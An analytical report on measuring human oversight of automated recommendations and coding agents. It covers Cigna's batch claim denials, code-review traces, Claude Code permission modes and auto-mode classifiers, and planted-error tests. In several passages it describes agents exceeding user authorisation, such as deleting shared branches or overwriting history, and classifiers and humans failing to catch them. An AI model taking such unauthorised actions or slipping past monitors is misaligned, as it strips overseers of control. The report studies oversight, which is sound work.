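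In time-use coding, an observer labels each stretch of work by activity, or the operator labels it herself while watching a recording. For programmers, this separates writing code from checking a suggestion, which a timer can't do because both happen in the same window. Labeling is slow, and the categories overlap when someone edits a suggestion to find out whether it is right.

All four methods start timing when the recommendation appears, so they leave out what the operator already knew about the patient or the program and any sorting that a colleague or another system did beforehand. They also don't account for expertise. A senior radiologist may recognise a normal scan in a fraction of the time a trainee needs, so ranking operators by review time could put the best one last. It is safer to compare an operator's times with her own times on similar cases.

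### The reading-time floor

For text, a simple calculation gives the least time a full review could take. Let W be the number of words in a file, r the operator's reading speed in words per minute, and t the minutes she spent on it. The share of the file she can have read is at most

r·t / W.

At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word file takes five minutes to read. An operator who approves it after 30 seconds can have read at most 120 words, a tenth of the file. Even at twice that speed, she could have read at most a fifth, and to finish the file in 30 seconds she would have to read 2,400 words a minute.

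The calculation shows that the operator didn't read the whole file in that time, but not that she failed to judge the recommendation. She may have read the file the day before, or the answer may depend on one laboratory value that an experienced reviewer can find in 30 seconds. The calculation is the strongest evidence of an inadequate review when a rule requires her to consider the entire file and she had no earlier access to it.

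This method also works for a whole day's workload, even if the operator approves files in batches. In eight hours she can read at most 96 files of 1,200 words, so if she signs off 400, she has left at least 76% of the text unread. The total doesn't show how she divided her time. She could have read 96 files in full and ignored the rest, or read about the first quarter of each.

It matters which part of a task researchers time. When AI drafts replies to patients, for example, clinicians read more and type less. A clinic that timed only the whole task might see no change, even though its clinicians had gone from writing replies to checking them. At 240 words a minute, a 180-word draft takes 45 seconds to read, so a clinician who sends it unchanged ten seconds after it appears can have read at most 40 words.

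Scans have no word count, so a minimum reading time can't be calculated for radiologists in the same way. If a radiologist works faster with software that marks suspected bleeds, the mark may have led her to the bleed sooner, or she may have stopped searching the rest of the scan. If she works more slowly, she may be examining false alarms. Comparing her times on correct and incorrect marks would help, because a radiologist who slows down when the mark is wrong has probably noticed a problem, even if she ends up accepting the mark.

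### Claim denials at Cigna

Review time became evidence in a dispute over how the American health insurer Cigna rejects claims. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary, without using anything like a language model. Cigna pays the claims that match and sends the rest for denial to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

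At 240 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Over 300,000 claims, 1.2 seconds each adds up to 100 hours of work, shared among all the doctors involved. The 1.2 seconds is an average and doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed off denials in batches, and one doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. The former employees also said that medical directors saw no patient records in this process, which suggests that the average doesn't leave out time spent studying the claims beforehand.

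Cigna's monthly scorecards provide an independent check on the reported average of 1.2 seconds per case. They listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials. One director handled 121,000 cases in the first two months of 2022, which contain about 330 working hours. Even if she did nothing else, she had at most ten seconds per case. That is about eight times the reported average, but still too little time to read a patient's file.

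Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer reply on its website, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. The reply does not include a review time. Cigna adds that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also denies that the process involves algorithms or artificial intelligence, although matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

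The reply has some merit. If the only question is whether a diagnosis is on a list, the software has already checked, and a doctor needs hardly any time to confirm the result. But then whoever wrote the list makes the decision. ProPublica describes a patient whose claim for a vitamin D test Cigna denied as not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then examined the patient's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Spending longer on the batch screen would not have helped the first doctor if the relevant facts were in a record she couldn't see there.

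No court has established the 1.2 seconds as a fact. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) includes the figure as an allegation, which a judge assumes to be true at that stage without ruling on it. The court found, on the evidence then before it, that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and these three had no such letters. The average review time can't be applied to a particular claim until someone has shown that the claim went through PxDx.

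The judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward for at least some plaintiffs, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the court had set trial for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The stipulation also mentions a second class action, in Connecticut, over PxDx. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of three million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

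*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes another Cigna case, in which a medical director, Debby Day, took the time to catch errors in files that nurses had reviewed, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial. People made these mistakes, but an operator would have to read just as closely to catch the same ones in a system's recommendation. Cigna tracks every minute its doctors spend on such decisions, and Day said her bosses told her to work faster. Once an employer uses review time as a target, a short time may reflect the target more than the difficulty of the case.

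### Reviews of AI-written code

GitHub shows when a programmer submitted a pull request and when a maintainer merged it, but not how long anyone looked at it. A change that waited three days may have received three minutes of attention. Researchers who study public projects therefore rely on the traces reviewers leave.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines such traces in 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The paper, which proposes auditing whether developers understand their own work, compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

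The researchers identified AI use from notes that coding agents add to commits, from agents' own accounts and from the names that agents give to branches (separate working copies of the code). By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had at least one of these traces. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no traces and some projects erase them when merging pull requests.

Reviewers had more to read in 2026 than in 2024, as the median amount of code submitted per quarter among 337 regular contributors rose from 6,260 lines to 17,720. At an illustrative speed of 400 lines an hour, reading the median contributor's code would have taken 16 hours a quarter in 2024 and 44 hours in 2026. The real increase may be smaller, since the line counts include files that programs generate and nobody needs to read line by line.

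A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted at least one formal review within eight weeks. The share reviewed stayed near 80% for pull requests without a trace of AI and was typically lower for those with one, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. In June 2026 the two rates were 78.8% and 71.2%. Both are far above the roughly 39% implied by the research on agent pull requests that *Who Finishes the Job?* cites. The difference may arise because prominent AI projects have stricter review habits or because Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged pull requests.

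The gap between the two rates depends on the weighting. The figures above count every pull request equally, so projects with many of them dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of core contributors, the June rates were 78.2% for pull requests without a trace of AI and 78.1% for those with one. The lower rate for AI code therefore seems to come from projects that merge many pull requests with few core contributors, and it isn't typical of the projects where most core contributors work.

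Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These "fleet operators" use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of their merged pull requests in early 2024, but only 19.8% in June 2026. Part of that fall comes from repositories that entered the sample later. In repositories active throughout, people reviewed 43.6% in June 2026. The definition is based only on volume, so some of these accounts may be submitting routine updates without any AI.

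### Comments per line of code

A formal review can consist of one click, so Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines. They divided the total by the number of lines changed in the reviewed pull requests, counting at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request and at most 20,000 lines. Such records of reviewing may be informative, since earlier research cited in the paper found that participation in code review predicted software quality, as measured by defects found after release.

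The comment rate fell by about half. Dividing the study's monthly totals by the number of reviewed pull requests gives a second rate, which fell much less:

| Reviewed pull requests | Lines changed per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI, January–March 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| No trace of AI, June 2026 | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| Trace of AI, June 2026 | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

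Comments per line fell by 54% for pull requests without a trace of AI and were 64% below the 2024 level for those with one. Comments per pull request were only about a quarter lower in both groups, so most of the fall in comments per line came from larger pull requests. If the extra lines needed checking, comments per line is the right measure, because a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code has probably examined each line less closely. If many of the extra lines were generated files, comments per line exaggerates the decline.

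Comments are a loose proxy for attention in other ways too. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had any line comments, but someone may have read the rest without commenting. Line comments also become rarer when code improves, when an automated reviewer has already pointed out the faults, or when reviewers put their discussion in a review's summary text, which the study didn't count.

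AI may still affect review, even though the fall was similar in both groups. Some AI use leaves no trace, so the group with no trace of AI contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. Reviewers who get more and more AI-written changes may also have less time for everyone else's. The study can't separate these explanations, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the decline only as suggestive of reduced attention. They also warn that stable figures would not be evidence of good understanding.

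AI companies could measure review more directly because they have logs of their staff's sessions with coding agents. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using these logs to estimate how often and for how long people inspect an agent's output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track how researchers divide their time, and that outside organisations build time-tracking software to help. Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine work could free researchers to do more checking. Researchers could also use that time to make the next system more capable, and pull requests don't show which they did.

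## Auto-approve settings and interruptions in coding agents

Acceptance rates and review times cover only the recommendations that reach an operator. Users of coding agents can choose settings that let most actions run without their approval, so changing one setting may affect their authority more than thousands of individual approvals. Vendors can count how often users choose these settings and how often they interrupt an agent while it is working. The most detailed public figures are about Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which sells the product and published some of the figures to justify changing it.

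### Who approves an action

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file, edit one, fetch a web page or run a command. For each call, the software around the model checks the user's permission settings, then runs the call, blocks it or shows the user a permission prompt. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

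Users can reduce prompts with allow-rules, which let every command that matches a pattern run without approval. A narrow rule might cover only a program that formats code. A rule for all commands starting with "python" is far broader, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Users can also write deny-rules, which block matching actions in every mode, and ask-rules, which always produce a prompt.

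The permission mode sets what happens when no rule applies. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Where the user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder | Before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, such as moving and copying | Before other commands; after the edits |
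| Plan | Reading, plus commands a classifier approves if auto mode is available | When the agent presents its plan, before it edits anything |
| Auto | Everything a classifier doesn't block | In her request and settings, and after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved tools; the software refuses the rest | In her settings, beforehand |
| Bypass | Almost everything | In her request, by interrupting, or afterwards |

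Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated machines, where a mistake can do little damage. Even in bypass mode, a few prompts still appear, for example before the agent deletes critical folders.

In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second AI model that judges whether an action may go ahead, takes over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks as of March 2026. Tools that can't change anything run at once, as do actions that match the user's narrower allow-rules. The software ignores the user's broadest rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it assesses the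 same material again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The second assessment reduced the share of harmless actions the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the classifier let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test contained no dangerous actions that everyone had missed.

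In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which the classifier took as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. With permission prompts, the user would have decided whether to allow this, but in auto mode the classifier infers consent from what the user has already written. Anthropic says that auto mode improves on bypass mode but is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

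OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers similar choices, including an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode.

### The February 2026 study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people give agents, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but for agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, they could examine only single tool calls, of which they sampled 998,481. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data, so a Claude model classified it.

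Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approve, meaning that they approved no action by hand. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

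Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters but doesn't require approving every action.

The agent can also leave a decision to the user by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of stops in the sample) was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks an approach may determine more of the result than by approving commands, but an acceptance rate doesn't include that choice. The agent still selects which questions to ask and which options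 to offer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

People were less involved when agents on other companies' systems did more complex work. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits on the involvement visible in the data, because manual checks showed that the classifying model sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none, but was nearly always right when it labeled them as having none. People may have reviewed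 the work later in ways the data doesn't show.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether it had succeeded.

### Monitoring or less supervision

The rise in interruptions is some evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, since people who had stopped watching would be unlikely to interrupt more. But the published rates are also compatible with experienced users supervising less overall.

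Anthropic reports interruptions by user experience but doesn't separate sessions with and without auto-approve. For example, experienced users might interrupt 15% of turns when they approve actions by hand and none when they use auto-approve. If 40% of their turns were under auto-approve, their overall rate would be 9%, as in the study. The increase in interruptions with experience would then come entirely from users who still approved actions by hand.

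The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic's analysis by experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have auto-approved and interrupted more from the start, in which case the difference between them and newer users would be weak evidence of how people change with experience.

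Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and harder tasks require more input. If their turns are longer, the agent has more time in each one to do something worth interrupting.

Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would have interrupted to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

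Interruptions also have to make up for the rejections that disappear with the prompts. Suppose a user rejects 3% of permission prompts, the rate Anthropic published in August 2026, and decides on each independently. If a turn contains k prompts, the probability that she rejects at least one is

1 − 0.97ᵏ.

The share of sessions with no manual approval is about 20 percentage points higher among the most experienced users than among the newest. If these extra sessions have a typical number of turns and users reject 3% of permission prompts, the share of all turns with a rejection falls by 0.2 × (1 − 0.97ᵏ), where k is the number of prompts per turn. This drop equals the four-point rise in interruptions when k is about 7. With fewer prompts per turn, experienced users step in more often than new users, and with more prompts they step in less often. At the 7% rejection rate that Anthropic published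 in March, the break-even point is about three prompts. If the study didn't already count rejections as interruptions, a higher interruption rate can therefore accompany a fall in the total number of times users step in.

*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, draws a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic does. It says that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rates of auto-approval and interruption both roughly doubled, so the disagreement is partly about whether interrupting four more turns in a hundred is a large increase.

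The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is equally hard to interpret. The number of interventions depends on how many mistakes the agent makes, what share of them the user catches, and how often the user steps in for other reasons. An equally attentive user would intervene less if the agent made 40% fewer mistakes, which the doubled success rate makes plausible. But a user who had stopped checking the agent's work would also intervene less. Researchers can't tell from a rise or fall in interventions how closely people supervise the agent unless they also know how often it went wrong.

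To tell whether people who use auto-approve are monitoring the agent or just supervising it less, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they switch, on similar tasks, and count interruptions per hour of agent work. Someone other than the user would also need to mark the turns in which the agent made a serious mistake. Users who monitor should interrupt those turns much more often than other turns, and soon after the mistake. Users who supervise less would interrupt turns with and without mistakes at similar rates, or find the mistake only when they came back to a finished task, and more mistakes would remain in the committed code. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so it can't show a change of habit for most of them.

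Little of the data comes from outside Anthropic. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It defines supervision as the share of a turn during which the user is active and calls 30% or less "low". Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. This pattern follows partly from the definition of a turn, which ends when the user next types something and so can only become long if she leaves the agent alone. Some long turns also consist mostly of waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because automated tests hadn't finished. Testing Anthropic's interpretation requires distinguishing users who interrupt an agent from users who give it more context, which Jellyfish can't do.

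### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggests many users approve without reviewing. The rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the acceptance formula gives 97% both for users who stop every bad command and for users who stop hardly any. Better evidence of careless approval comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

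Before starting a larger task, Claude can present a plan and ask for approval. Users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Since they contradicted the agent this often, a general reluctance to do so can't explain why they approved 97% of single actions. But the difference doesn't prove that they ignored the prompts for single actions. A plan gives users more to object to, and someone who likes most of it may reject it to change one detail.

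Approving a plan may determine more of the outcome than approving individual actions. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page. The agent proposes storing results and reusing them. She rejects this because her customers need current prices, so the agent proposes rewriting the database query instead. She accepts that plan, then approves all 40 commands that follow, most of which open files or run tests. Her acceptance rate for command prompts is 100%, even though she determined the approach by rejecting the first plan. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the value of being informed depends on how often the two parties want different things. Given a plan, the agent's next command will usually be the one the user wants, but the plan itself may not be.

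She is also better placed to judge a plan than a long shell command. The plan concerns what her customers need and which compromises are acceptable, and she probably knows more about this than the agent does. To judge the command, she needs technical knowledge of its effects, and she may have to do it dozens of times in the middle of other work.

Plan approval has its own weaknesses. A plan rarely mentions every action, and the worst damage can come from a step that seemed too minor to include. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. Someone could sensibly have approved "clean up old branches" as a plan without wanting the shared branches deleted. The agent also writes the plan and can argue for it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic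 experiment in which researchers told the agent to favour a randomly chosen option, and analysts chose that option in 86% of decisions about method.

### Settings and the approval rate

Permission prompts cover only part of what agents do. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand as of June 2026, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. Anthropic's post doesn't specify whether the last two figures are percentages of all users or of those with a rule. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited shell access, and if they refer to those with a rule, about a quarter of all users did.

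Sixty-two percent of users had at some time used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% isn't comparable with the 20% to 40% in the February study, which counted sessions without any manual approval, however they started.

Because of these settings, the 97% covers only the actions that still produced a prompt. Suppose that out of 1,000 shell commands, 250 run in bypass mode, 350 match an allow-rule and 400 produce a prompt. Users who reject 3% of the prompts stop 12 commands, or 1.2% of the total. Nobody decides individually whether to run the 60% that produce no prompt, so an approval rate for all 1,000 would be meaningless.

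Anthropic reported a lower approval rate, 93%, in March 2026. The two figures don't establish that users became more or less compliant, because neither post gives the period or the number of users and prompts behind its figure. Allow-rules were spreading and auto mode had become available, so the later figure may also cover different people and commands. These changes could have moved the rate in either direction. If users write rules for harmless commands, the remaining prompts are riskier and users should reject more of them. If the users who rejected most often moved to auto mode, the approval rate among the rest would be higher.

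### When a classifier becomes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code now start all interactive terminal sessions in auto mode.

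This change removes most of the approvals that Anthropic used to compute the 97%. The remaining prompts come mainly from people who chose manual mode, from ask-rules, and from sessions in which the classifier blocked several actions. People who switch back to manual mode probably want to review actions, and an agent that has been blocked repeatedly is probably attempting something risky. The approval rate could therefore fall sharply without any user becoming more careful.

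The share of sessions with a blocked action is hard to interpret because it includes false alarms. Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the March test, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). It would be more useful to measure the share of blocks that users reverse and what they decide when a blocked action is referred to them.

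In auto mode, users control what the agent does mostly through how they word their requests and configure the classifier. They can specify which servers it trusts, which kinds of action it blocks and which exceptions it makes. Anthropic supplies defaults for all of these, including more than 20 rules for blocking, so a user who never changes them relies on Anthropic's view of what is dangerous. The share of users who change the defaults would indicate how many have made these decisions themselves. Anthropic reports less unintended harm in auto mode than under manual approval, but less harm doesn't necessarily mean that users have more say in what the agent does.

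### Measuring whole tasks

When agents work for hours at a time, a company can also ask who directed the whole task. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results.

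Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The rise suggests people now start more work with a general request and specify fewer steps. But every task at AL4 has a human supervisor by definition, so the index doesn't measure how much that person decides. A researcher who rejects the agent's design twice and one who approves a result she hasn't read can both be supervising work that Claude leads. Bodkin and colleagues object that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the work.

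The ratings are uncertain. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived them from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. If a researcher considers three ideas and gives Claude the best one, the records may include only her request, and the index would then understate her part. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

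Outsiders can't easily check the result. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, received extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

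Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises these agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another automated system reviews the records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated checks and passes about 50, or one in 2,000 of those, to people. The monitoring system therefore rarely involves people, though employees who started the agents may examine much more of their work.

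Staff attention seems scarce. Inc. Russia describes an Anthropic study of its employees in which agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. Even a non-technical employee would need half her working day to read everything her agents produced. The long waits suggest that people still control when much of the work proceeds, but they have too little time to read all of it before replying.

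Bodkin and colleagues say that OpenAI has reported how often its agents need human intervention, by estimated task duration. They object that an intervention rate doesn't separate people who understand the code from people who react only to its output or failures. Someone who intervened might have noticed a flaw in an experiment's design, or pasted in an error message and asked the agent to try again.

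A task without an intervention is just as ambiguous, because a person may have followed it closely and found nothing to change. Companies' intervention rates are also comparable only if they count interventions the same way. A task with ten interventions counts once in the share of tasks that needed help, but adds ten to the total behind an average like Anthropic's 3.3 per session.

### Permission lists and surveys of major decisions

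Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research. Two of them, permission lists and surveys of high-stakes decisions, bear most directly on who decides. The paper lists both among the easiest for companies to start with.

A permission list states how much human approval or review, if any, AI systems need for each action. For example, an agent might be allowed to start a small experiment alone but need a researcher's consent for a large training run. The company has to define the actions that matter, collect the permissions from its teams and keep the list up to date. Comparing successive versions would show which decisions the company had handed over to AI, even if no individual prompt or approval had changed.

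A list of which actions an agent may take without approval records only its formal authority. In manual mode, Claude Code requires approval for shell commands, but a list based on that rule would miss users who had switched to bypass mode or written a broad allow-rule. Companies could correct for this by also reporting how many actions of each kind ran at each level of approval. They would also need to weight the actions by their consequences, because an agent that needs approval for 99% of its actions may still have a lot of power if the other 1% includes launching training runs.

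In the proposed surveys, staff report how AI contributed to important choices, such as which research to pursue, whether to begin a training run or whether to release a model. Chan and colleagues suggest running a survey each time such a decision arises and asking how much oversight people exercised over AI's part in it. This could reveal influence that approval logs don't record. For example, if managers choose a research programme after reading an AI-written comparison of the options, there may be no recommendation to accept or reject. A weakness of the surveys is that staff have to judge AI's influence on their own thinking. Mediafax reports that in the experiment with analysts, 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

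Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. Greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written code and analyses were also rising. They propose tracking the share of these outputs with defects at each level of oversight. If reviewed outputs had as many defects as unreviewed ones, the reviews would appear to be achieving little. Companies would have to compare similar work, though, because people probably review the riskiest outputs most closely.

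Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures include no threshold for when automation has gone too far. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level at which its published figures would trigger limits on the work. A company could therefore report that Claude led 26% of its research, and later 60%, without having committed to do anything differently.

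## Testing whether operators catch errors and understand what they approve

An approval log rarely shows which recommendations were wrong, so it can't show whether the operator would have stopped a wrong one. In a planted-error test, researchers put a recommendation they know is wrong among ordinary ones and record whether the operator stops it.

### How a planted-error test works

Researchers start with recommendations whose quality they have already established. They add errors, present everything in the usual way and don't tell the operator which items are wrong. They also make sure an approved error can do no harm, for example by changing the command the operator sees but not the one that runs.

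Because the researchers know which recommendations are bad, they can measure the catch rate, s, separately from the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects, f. An acceptance rate combines the two. Suppose two operators each review 100 recommendations, ten of which are planted errors, and both stop nine of the ten, a catch rate of 90%. The first also rejects two of the 90 good recommendations, and the second rejects 81. The second operator rejects good and bad recommendations equally often, so she isn't telling them apart. The difference s − f is about 88 percentage points for the first operator and zero for the second. A catch rate published without f may therefore reflect general suspicion rather than judgement.

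The test also covers errors of omission, which usually don't appear in logs. If software marks nothing on a scan with a known cancer, researchers can see whether the radiologist finds the cancer.

Whether the result applies to ordinary work depends partly on how common the planted errors are. Someone who encounters an error in every fourth case may become more watchful than someone who encounters one in a thousand. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously shift the point at which a radiologist calls a mammogram suspicious. Planting fewer errors avoids this problem but leaves researchers with little data on each person.

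### Dangerous commands in a coding agent

Anthropic reported a planted-error test of permission prompts in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

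Testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

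| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

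Human catch rates fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit plausibly explains the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic doesn't report a false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. If testers rejected harmless prompts about that often, a catch rate of 17% would show some ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, but a rate of 5% would be hardly better than rejecting at random. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test, so its 89% catch rate here probably isn't the result of blocking indiscriminately.

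The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what programmers would catch in their own projects. The experiment could understate their catch rate because the testers had no code of their own to lose and might reasonably have approved destructive commands, assuming that a test environment contained nothing of value. Programmers who know their project may also see at once that a command points to the wrong folder. But the experiment could overstate the catch rate, because people may take more care than usual when they are being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

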